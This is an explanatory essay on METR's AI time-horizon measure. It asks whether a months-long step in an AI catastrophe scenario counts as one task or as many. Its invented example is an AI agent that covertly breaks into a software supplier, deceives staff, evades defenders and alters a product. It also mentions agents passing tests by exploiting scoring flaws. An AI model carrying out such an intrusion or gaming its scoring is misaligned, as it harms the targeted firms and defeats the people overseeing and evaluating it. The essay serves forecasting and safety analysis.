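# Whether a months-long step in an AI catastrophe scenario counts as one task or a chain of short ones

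## What a time horizon measures and what a scenario step is

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take to do the work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a job over many actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and forecasters now use it widely to estimate when AI systems will be able to do work of a given size.

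Some of those forecasts concern catastrophes. A scenario in which AI systems seize power or break into computer networks on a large scale usually has several stages, or scenario steps, and each must succeed for the scenario to continue. Many of these steps would take skilled people months or years.

In an invented example, an AI agent has to break into the network of a company whose software runs inside thousands of other firms, stay there unnoticed, and learn enough about how the company builds its products to alter one of them. Suppose this would take 2,000 hours of skilled work, or about four months for three people, and that the agent has a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. If the step is a single task, it is fifty times as long as the tasks the agent has even odds of completing, and the agent will very probably fail. If the step is a chain of fifty one-week tasks, with the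 results saved and tested after each, the agent already has even odds on every task, and the outcome depends on what happens when one fails. The agent and the work are the same in both cases, so a forecaster using the 40-hour figure has to decide whether to count the step as one task or fifty.

### How METR obtains the number

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks whose results a program can score. Nearly all are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

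Next, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For example, times of two hours and eight hours have a geometric mean of four hours and an ordinary mean of five. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 timed attempts and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had none.

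METR left failed human attempts out of its task times. On the two sets that hold the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If half the people who try a task fail, the task is probably longer than the finishers' times suggest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, redid the calculation to account for the failures, and the agents' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

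The agents then attempt the same tasks, eight times each in the original study and six in METR's later practice. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Its staff also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

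p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β, so for a given β only the ratio of h to t matters.

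The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives four-to-one odds of success. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The agent in the invented example, which has even odds at 40 hours, would then have an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. Extended to 2,000 hours, its curve gives a 2 to 5% chance of success.

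That last figure was calculated, not measured, and there are good reasons to distrust it. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If equal multiples of human time do not add equal difficulty within the range METR has measured, we cannot assume that they do between one week and one year.

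A 50% time horizon partly reflects which tasks an agent can do at all, rather than even odds on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed piece of work therefore helps when the agent's results on it vary, but does little when the agent always fails.

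### What the number leaves out

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert about two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several drafts. Running for three days does not show that an agent has a three-day horizon, since an expert might have finished the same work in a morning.

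A time horizon also does not measure the share of jobs an agent can do. METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything that employees do in a working day. The people who set the times started each task with little context, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would, whereas most employees know their project well. An agent's ability also differs greatly between fields. Finally, unlike most paid work, the tasks have clear instructions, no colleagues to consult and a result that a program can score.

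Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 study's main authors, compared time horizons across fields in a later note for METR. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Few scenario steps involve only one field. The invented intrusion is mostly software work, but it may also require deceiving an employee or judging how suspicious the company's security staff have become. The software horizon measures only some of the abilities the intrusion requires, and it could fail because the AI is weak in one of the others.

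In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, David Rein, who co-wrote the study, discussed why time should stand for difficulty. Models could solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet they struggled with errands, so METR wanted to separate the length of a task from the expertise it demands. Rein tentatively suggested that length is closer to the number of actions a task requires. The separation is incomplete, because one of METR's longer tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output in an altered version of an old hashing algorithm, which Rein described as depending more on expertise than on a long series of actions. Two tasks of equal length may therefore differ in structure, and a long series of actions offers more places to stop and test the work than a single hard idea that takes just as many hours.

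### What METR counts as one task

METR's rule for what counts as a long task bears directly on the invented step. Each task should form a connected whole that nobody could "trivially split into independent pieces". By this rule, someone who solves 1,000 separate maths problems of one hour each has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could each take a portion and work at the same time.

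METR's contrasting example is iteratively debugging a complex system. Each fix exposes more problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Ten people who each took a tenth of the system could not debug it in a tenth of the time.

The rule is easy to apply to some scenario steps. An attacker who tries the same known weakness on 5,000 machines is doing a short task 5,000 times, however many hours that takes. Working out how an unfamiliar company builds its software, while its defenders change things in response, looks much more like debugging.

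Work that has to happen in order but might still be divided among workers is harder to classify. Suppose the 2,000 hours divide into fifty pieces, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Because these pieces are not independent, the step is not simply a 40-hour task done fifty times under METR's rule. But one worker may not need to carry 2,000 hours of experience through to the end, since the result of each piece, together with a good written record, may hold everything the next piece needs. METR's rule settles how to count parallel work but gives no clear answer for dependent work with good records, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about months-long steps.

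METR has had little need to decide what counts as one task, because its tasks have been short enough for one person to do alone. A project of several months usually involves meetings, notes, staff changes and interim results that somebody checks, and anyone estimating its length has to decide whether those are part of the task or boundaries between tasks.

### Working time, calendar time and the number of people

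In the note for METR, Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. "Labor" excludes time spent waiting, and "serial" excludes hours of work that could be done in parallel, so the measure covers only work in which later hours build on earlier ones.

These distinctions hardly matter for METR's own tasks. One person works on each task continuously until it is done, so the elapsed time and the hours of work are nearly the same. The two differ in a step that lasts for months. Kwa counts a month of work as 167 hours, so 2,000 hours is a year for one person or four months for three. Fifty people could finish in a week, but only if the work divided into fifty independent parts, and METR would not count work like that as a long task.

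Calendar time can also overstate the length of a task. An intrusion might last six months but contain only 60 hours of work, because the attackers have to wait for the right employee to answer a message and then for the company's next quarterly release. People would call this a six-month operation, but in working time it is a task of a week and a half, not far beyond an agent with a 40-hour horizon. Waiting does add risks, since passwords expire and defenders repair weaknesses in the meantime, and a count of working hours leaves these risks out. A faster agent would still face them, because it can't make the quarterly release come sooner.

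So a forecaster who reads that a real operation "took eight months" knows very little about its length in METR's sense, because it could have taken a few dozen working hours or, with a large team, tens of thousands.

The length of a step also depends on whose hours are counted. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the estimate of 2,000 hours comes from people who have spent years on similar targets, then the step is longer than 2,000 hours on METR's scale, though probably by much less than a factor of 18. The test used small repairs, where a newcomer spends most of the time learning the code, and in a project of several months that learning happens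 mainly at the start.

Kwa was wary of the whole range. Most tasks that take people months require collaboration, and METR's tasks had none. Kwa said the data could not show whether an AI system with a three-year horizon would do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or entirely alone, because no task in the collection involved an exchange with a person over several turns.

### Where the measurements stand

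In the 2025 study, the best agent, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Agents soon became too capable to be measured well with those tasks. When METR (2026) released a larger collection in January, 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of these, and the other times were estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) put the total at about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and said the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice.

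The effect on individual readings was large. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

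METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task collection includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline figures from the news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did less well on work that calls for judgment.

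Human times in the new collection of longer tasks are still mostly estimates, as Faisal also notes, so the one-week figure depends on people's guesses about how long such work would take them. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons, since it changed by less than 10% under every variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

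Going from today's horizon of 40 hours to the invented step's 2,000 is a little over five and a half doublings. That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or more than three years at the older pace of seven months. If today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the 20-month estimate shifts by only about four months. A forecaster who counts the step as one task therefore expects models to reach even odds of completing it in the summer of 2028 at the earliest, if the trend holds over a range where METR has hardly any data. A forecaster who counts it as fifty week-long pieces thinks leading models already have even odds on each piece.

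## The case for counting a months-long step as one task

In 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of about two hours, one forecaster counted a whole catastrophe as a single long task and concluded that AI was very unlikely to cause one within six months. The forecaster defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 100 million people, caused by AI systems acting on their own rather than by people misusing them. The forecaster assumed that an AI system would have to be very competent at agentic work to do this, and that the time horizon is the best measure of that competence. The job would probably take people many decades or even centuries of skilled labour. To be cautious, the forecaster used one work-year, or 2,000 hours, as a lower bound, and inferred that an AI system needs a time horizon at least that long to cause a catastrophe.

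Going from two hours to 2,000 hours takes almost exactly ten doublings. Horizons were then doubling about every six months, so ten doublings would take about five years. To fit them into six months, the horizon would have to double about every two and a half weeks.

The forecaster then asked whether a breakthrough could speed up progress that much. The forecaster estimated that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was worth about one year of progress, so five inventions of that size would have to arrive within half a year. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have produced five or more years of progress in a short time, but only in one narrow field. The forecaster put the chance of a one-year horizon within six months at about 3%.

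No such jump came within six months, but the gap has closed faster than it would have at the sum's rate of one doubling every six months. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. At the sum's rate, horizons would have reached about 13 hours by November 2026. Faisal relays a figure of about 40 hours from METR's November update, though some of the difference may come from the new task collection. The gap has shrunk from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 50, and the estimated time to close it has fallen from five years to the 20 months worked out above.

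Whether the work counts as one task or many changes the date more than a hundredfold error in the amount of labour does. If a catastrophe takes a century of work instead of a year, the extra factor of 100 adds between six and seven doublings, or two years at the current pace. Someone who counts that century as a single task would wait 44 months for even odds, while someone who divides it into week-long pieces would not need to wait for even odds on each piece.

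Even if a 2,000-hour step counts as one task, an AI system with a shorter horizon might complete it, because the horizon is the task length at which the system's chance of success is one half. On METR's fitted curve, an agent with a 500-hour horizon would have a 20 to 25% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, and one with a 125-hour horizon would have a 6 to 10% chance. These figures extend the curve far beyond the tasks METR has measured, but if they are roughly right, the risk becomes serious a year or more before the horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

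### Why the work might not divide

The reasons for counting the 2,000 hours as one task come from the kind of work involved, not from the sum. The invented intrusion into a software company illustrates them.

Suppose that in the second week the attackers choose which employee's account to take over. That choice determines which systems they can see in the tenth week and what traces they leave for the defenders. If they chose badly, they may not find out until the tenth week, when redoing that week's work will not help. METR's tasks are rarely like this. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of them punish a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would have made human timings more expensive to collect. They contrast this with chess, where one blunder can decide the game.

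The company also changes while the attackers are inside it. If it replaces its login system in the second month, a list of fifty pieces drawn up at the start would be out of date. The attackers would have to rebuild their plan, and to do that they need to understand why each part of the old one was there. METR's tasks seldom test this ability to revise a plan either, because their environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, and none involves another autonomous agent.

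No one outside the operation divides up the work, either. In a company, a manager can split a year-long project into assignments, check the results and tell people when priorities change. An AI system working against the people around it would have to do all of this itself. Kwa and colleagues found that agents often could not tell whether their own solution was correct when they had no easy way to test it. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe carried a penalty. An intruder is in a similar position, because each look around the network risks detection.

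Those observations come from early-2025 models, and AI systems may be able to manage themselves in ways that people cannot. Cotra points out that AI agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more task-tracking and documentation than any human team. But managing the work would then be part of the step. Someone who counts the step as one task can reply that this management lasts for the whole step and may be the part that cannot be split.

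Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the environment changes and whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but their performance improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. If the same holds for scenario steps, an intrusion would be harder than a cleaner task of the same length, which would delay success by some number of doublings without slowing the trend. The test can't settle the matter, because even METR's messiest tasks were far tidier than breaking into a defended company.

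### METR's one-month threshold

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI systems would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, a much lower threshold than 2,000 hours. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at the current pace models would get there around the middle of 2027. Their central estimate in 2025 was mid-2029, though they said the date could fall in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

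They chose a month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had defined a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month of working hours for the task. He argued that such a system would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to finish their onboarding and become useful after about a month, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might also be able to learn its way around an unfamiliar organisation.

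In the study, the researchers "cannot rule out" that a system capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society and perhaps cause catastrophic harm. They do not claim that a month is enough, or that less than a month is safe. They also note that their forecast is for software tasks, whereas Ngo's definition covers nearly everything a knowledgeable person might do.

Their point about onboarding is a problem for the 2,000-hour threshold. If an agent can learn how a company works in the first month and act on what it has learned, the other eleven months may not require a new ability. The forecaster who made the 2,000-hour argument listed as one of its weaknesses that mastering one-week tasks might suddenly make an agent capable of one-year tasks.

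*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, an essay on LessWrong, examines that possibility. Employers often give people a week-long work trial for a job that will last years, and those who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. This suggests that the difference between a week's work and a year's is fairly small for humans. The same doesn't hold for AI systems, which can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the corresponding jobs. METR's tasks also resemble work trials more than ordinary weeks at work. By the time an AI system can do a real week's work well enough to continue for a year, its horizon on METR's tasks may be several months. So the 40-hour figure does not show that leading models have reached the point where longer work becomes easy.

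If later doublings come more easily than earlier ones, the 20-month estimate is too long. Forecasters have little data on whether they do. In the note for METR, Kwa cites the AI Futures timelines model, in which one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Whether hours measure difficulty

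All these sums assume that a step's length in human hours indicates how hard it is for an AI system. Adam Scholl disputes this in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025). Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Scholl doubts that time is a common measure of difficulty for tasks as different as digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war.

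Scholl also argues that METR's tasks are a biased sample. A program can score a task only if someone can state in advance what a solution looks like. Such tasks tend to be easier than those where part of the work is finding out what would count as a solution, although Scholl allows for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. AI companies can also train models on anything they can score. Scholl therefore expects benchmarks to overstate what AI systems can do, and compares using them to forecast transformative AI with using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the moon landing.

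Several commenters defended the measure. One compared METR's trend to scaling laws, which describe how regularly language models improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. Nobody had a theory of why that improvement should carry over to so many useful abilities, but it did. Scholl replied that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that it is unclear how much even they should constrain forecasts of AI timelines. One of the METR study's authors objected to Scholl's account of the checks in the paper. Scholl corrected part of it but still thought the checks were too narrow to show when AI would be able to transform the world.

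Another exchange was about the difference between how fast AI agents improve and how capable they are at a given time. A defender noted that agents scored lower on messier tasks but improved at nearly the same rate. A critic replied that forecasters need to know the level of ability, because they want to predict when an AI system will be able to take over the world or invent new science. The critic accepted that the measurements are relevant to automating AI research, but thought forecasters could learn "approximately nothing" from them about when those other abilities would arrive. The critic's point applies directly to the 2,000-hour argument, which depends on an absolute threshold as well as a doubling time.

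The most useful reply in favor of the single count says length might matter because a person with more time can try more approaches and build a better understanding of the problem. The number of possible courses of action grows exponentially with the length of the task, so finishing a long task requires keeping the search through them under control. On this view, digging a canal and factoring a number are poor counterexamples because the work is repetitive, while persuading a hostile leader is the sort of long task that matters. If the commenter is right, though, only the hours spent on connected search count, and we can't tell from a total such as 2,000 hours how many of those a step contains.

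Later evidence partly supports both sides. Within METR's mix of tasks, hours are a reasonable guide to difficulty, except in the flat stretch that Fithian found between two and thirty minutes. They are a poor guide on other kinds of tasks. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. Kwa did not know why. In the same note, Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

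Human times also become harder to interpret as tasks get longer. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but calling the proof a seven-year task would be odd, since most mathematicians given seven years would have failed. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes the people who finish it, and nobody has caused a catastrophe of the kind the 2,000-hour argument describes. The 2,000 hours are therefore a guess about how much work success would take, with no data on how many attempts would fail.

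Scholl's objection weakens reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. If hours do not measure difficulty, AI systems could reach a 2,000-hour horizon on software tasks and still be unable to deceive a suspicious security team. Systems with a much shorter horizon could also cause a catastrophe if they were good at its hardest parts. A thousandfold gap in hours was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

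### What a three-year horizon would mean

Even if hours do measure difficulty, it is unclear what a horizon of several years describes. Kwa asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback or could do the whole job alone, and results on METR's tasks cannot settle this because the tasks are self-contained.

If the 2,000-hour estimate for the invented intrusion comes from human hacking teams, those hours include the benefit of colleagues who spotted mistakes and a leader who changed the plan. One person with no help might need 3,000 hours or might never succeed. An AI system that receives no feedback from people has to meet this harder standard, so a 2,000-hour horizon based on supervised work might not be enough. This favours counting the intrusion as one task, and suggests that even a 2,000-hour threshold is too low.

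But the same facts make it hard to say what the threshold is. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback, and much of that work happens in teams. METR could hardly time people on year-long solo projects if almost nobody does them. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people who had attempted the tasks, they got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They considered this artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early, and nobody was paid for more than eight hours on a task. Even so, no one has measured a 2,000-hour horizon in a person, so a forecaster who requires one of an AI system is using a standard that no human has been shown to meet.

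### What total labour can show

Needing 2,000 hours of labour also does not imply needing a 2,000-hour horizon. Let W be the total labour in a step and L the length of its longest unsplittable piece, which one commenter on the argument called the "irreducible time horizon". L cannot be greater than W, but showing that a catastrophe takes at least 2,000 hours, or at least 200,000, puts no lower limit on L. The required horizon is as long as the total labour only if the work cannot be divided, which the 2,000-hour argument does not address.

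One way to find out how far work can be divided is to see how quickly a large team could do it. A colleague of Cotra at METR proposed that the calendar time a large team needs may reflect a task's intrinsic difficulty better than the time one person would need. The two times were about the same for METR's earlier tasks, which ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours, but Cotra expects they could soon diverge. Suppose the best possible team would need 250 working hours to complete the 2,000-hour intrusion, however many people joined. Today's 40-hour horizon would then have to grow about sixfold, which would take nine or ten months at the current pace instead of 20.

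Even the time a team would need does not show whether a step is one long task or a chain of short ones. If fifty week-long pieces must be done in order, a team of any size will need fifty weeks, even though a different person could do each piece. Such work calls for a long horizon only if the next worker cannot take over from the last. In the invented intrusion, that would be true if the attackers could not explain in writing which defenders seemed to suspect them, and why they had avoided certain machines, well enough for someone new to act on it.

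## The case for counting it as a chain of short tasks

Nikola Jurkovic of METR published the 2,000-hour argument in November 2025, in *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*. The most important reply came from a commenter on the post, who agreed that a large-scale AI catastrophe within six months was unlikely (below 5%) but did not think time horizons were a good reason to believe so. The commenter argued that AI systems could already do plenty of jobs that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. At 1,000 words an hour, a novelist would need a million hours, or 500 working years. A language model with a two-hour horizon can do it because the billion words could be 500,000 independent short stories of 2,000 words each.

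The commenter therefore proposed comparing time horizons with the longest part of a job that cannot be split, its "irreducible time horizon", instead of with the job's total labour. The commenter accepted that a catastrophe would take more than a year of human labour, but suggested that perhaps no single part of it would take a year. They were not sure that indivisible year-long tasks exist, and gave a coordinated cyberattack on the world's infrastructure as an example of a catastrophe with no obviously long part.

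The commenter guessed that the first AI systems with reliable one-month horizons would be no more limited by the length of a task than people are, and thought it unlikely but possible that one week would be enough. Another reader asked whether this meant horizons as METR measures them or the "True Time Horizon". The commenter said it was more the latter, but found the guess fairly plausible for well-defined AI research jobs too. The claim is modest, because such a system might still fail at many year-long projects, as people do.

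Writing many independent stories is an easy case, because METR's rule counts it as one short task done many times. The invented intrusion is harder, because each week's work starts from the results of the week before. To find the longest piece of such a step that can't be split, suppose skilled people work on it one after another. Each works for T hours and then leaves for good, and the next person has only the files and notes. The longest unsplittable piece is roughly the shortest T at which they still complete the step.

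The relay needs a cap on total labour, perhaps a hundred times the original 2,000 hours, because without one it might succeed by trying everything. Short shifts also add to the total labour. If a newcomer needs 30 hours to read the notes, a 40-hour shift leaves ten for new work, so 2,000 hours of work takes 8,000. AI agents read much faster than people, so they would lose less time to reading.

### Ngo's scale of task lengths

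Richard Ngo made a similar point two years before METR published its measurements. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI can sit exams and write short articles, and a 1-day AGI can negotiate a business deal or review a scientific paper.

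The scale ends at one year because Ngo thought a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take much longer. But Ngo wrote that people can almost always break them into subtasks that don't require a view of the whole project, though such a view often helps. So for nearly any project, the longest piece that can't be split would take about a year at most.

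Ngo's limit is twelve times the commenter's. It makes no difference to the invented intrusion, which takes only a year, but it would cut the required horizon for a step that took a century of labour by a factor of 100. So agreeing that long work can be divided doesn't settle whether a particular step can be. Ngo's standard is also much stricter than METR's, because a t-AGI has to beat most experts, while METR's requires success only half the time.

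Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for language models partly because a longer episode takes them further from the situations they were trained on. Dividing the work should reduce that problem, since each piece starts a new, short episode.

Some of the replies to Ngo described work that is hard to divide into short tasks. One commenter had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the device, the commenter had developed many personal concepts for thinking about it and could immediately list the consequences of a change such as using a weaker laser. The commenter contrasted this with summarising a 10,000-page book, which also takes a person a month but should be far easier for an AI system, partly because many copies can read at once.

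Ngo answered that a month of original lidar research was a one-month task, for which the scale already required a 1-month AGI. The example is good evidence that some unsplittable pieces last a month or two, longer than the one week that optimists hope for, but not that any last a year. Another reader suggested that becoming an expert could be a year-long piece, for instance learning higher mathematics from scratch or training as a surgeon. But language models already know much of what textbooks in established fields contain. An AI agent breaking into an unfamiliar company would have to learn how that company works, which is more like getting to know an unfamiliar lidar than going to medical school.

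### Why longer work divides more easily

In March 2026, Cotra gave the fullest account of why the pieces of a project that can't be split further might stop growing as projects get longer. Cotra starts with an hour's work, such as debugging one failing test. Having one person read the error message and another change a line of code wouldn't be useful, because the right next action depends on everything that came before.

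A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split. Different people could write the game's rules, graphics and input handling, but whoever writes the rules would need to know something about how the graphics work. It is probably fastest for one person to write the whole game, making many small decisions along the way.

Dividing work starts to help when a task takes about a month. For example, one person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory screen. Even someone working alone may benefit from a design document and a list of remaining tasks. When a project would take several years of labour, a team nearly always can and should break it into milestones and share them out.

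Cotra concluded that very few tasks naturally take a year, in the way that fixing a simple bug naturally takes an hour. Most big software projects seem to her to be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Proving a hard conjecture may be an exception, since a mathematician might struggle with it for a year before making a breakthrough. If other large projects can be completely divided into short tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would spend their working week dividing up the project while others did the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

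This argument relies on how people organise their work, which is biased evidence. Companies tend to take on projects they know how to divide, so finished projects leave out some of the work that can't be divided. An attacker can't always choose a project that divides. The people on a divided project also talk to each other constantly and fix many problems that the written plan didn't cover.

Still, the argument changed how Cotra saw the 2,000-hour argument. In a footnote, Cotra wrote that an argument like Jurkovic's would be much shakier in March 2026 than it had been less than four months earlier, when the best horizon was two hours. Most work could not be split into pieces short enough for agents with a two-hour horizon, but it is much less clear that this holds for a horizon of a week or two.

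### Months of work that agents have already done

If long projects are chains of short tasks, AI agents should sometimes finish projects far longer than their measured horizons, and on some kinds of software they do. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and others that adapted a large game to run on a new system. These jobs would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' horizons. Cotra estimated that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, when Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours.

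*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains in more detail why this happens (SWE stands for software engineering). Redwood gave agents two software projects, each of which would take a person roughly three to 30 years. The agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial one in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. A person spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

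The agents succeeded by writing a large set of tests and then improving the program to pass more of them. They made many bad decisions, but the tests exposed many of the resulting faults, which the agents could then fix. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks, on these software tasks.

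The same set-up did much worse on an AI research problem where the agents had to improve something already well optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. So agents may manage a project of many months when tests are easy to run and progress comes in small steps, but fail at a much shorter one that depends on a few good ideas. Redwood Research also says the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter than the one at 50%, even on the tasks that suit agents best.

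These results are the strongest evidence for counting the step as a chain of short tasks, because the agents actually did the work. However, they support that count only for projects with a similar structure. The invented 2,000-hour intrusion could include weeks of writing software, which an agent can test on its own machines, and weeks of judging what the company's defenders have noticed, for which no test exists.

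### The work of dividing

Someone has to divide the project into short tasks. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog imagined this being done by an orchestrator, an AI agent that hands out work to other agents, which would split a project of any length into pieces of T hours. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces, and expected time horizons on well-specified tasks to rise sharply once agents could handle pieces of the right length.

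Cotra thinks dividing everything this way probably won't fully work. Even when a team tracks its goals carefully, the project benefits a lot if everyone has a feel for the bigger picture, which written task lists don't fully capture. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that feel to carry it out might itself be a two-month task.

In that case the plan is the longest piece that can't be split. Two months is 334 working hours, about eight times today's horizon. But Cotra's guess covers only one size of project, and the horizon needed for other sizes depends on how planning time grows with the project. If a clean plan takes two months however big the project is, agents with a 334-hour horizon could take on projects of any size. If it always takes a third of the total time, the plan for a 2,000-hour intrusion takes about 670 hours, and no horizon is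 long enough for every project. In that second case, counting the intrusion as a chain would bring the forecast date forward by less than six months at the current pace.

Project managers usually sketch the stages first and work out the details of each one as it approaches, which spreads the planning over many shorter sessions. An estimate of two months is therefore probably too high for a project with loosely connected stages. It may be about right when an early choice restricts everything that follows, such as the attackers' choice of which employee's account to take over.

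AI agents also seem to be worse at this sort of work than at coding. In Redwood Research's trials, they often set priorities badly and tended to consider themselves finished too soon. Some of their mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project, because the agents had lost sight of its aim. One task in METR's November 2026 update asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the results useful. An orchestrator has a similar job at every checkpoint, where it must decide what would show that a piece of work is sound. Redwood Research found on its own projects that agents can make up for some of these weaknesses by working more thoroughly than any human team would, but the extra effort doesn't help much if they are working on the wrong thing.

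### Measuring the team instead of the individual

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. His example is counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One person might take ten hours, but a few hundred people could split up the pages and finish in minutes. For an AI system that can run as many copies as it needs, the team's time is the better guide.

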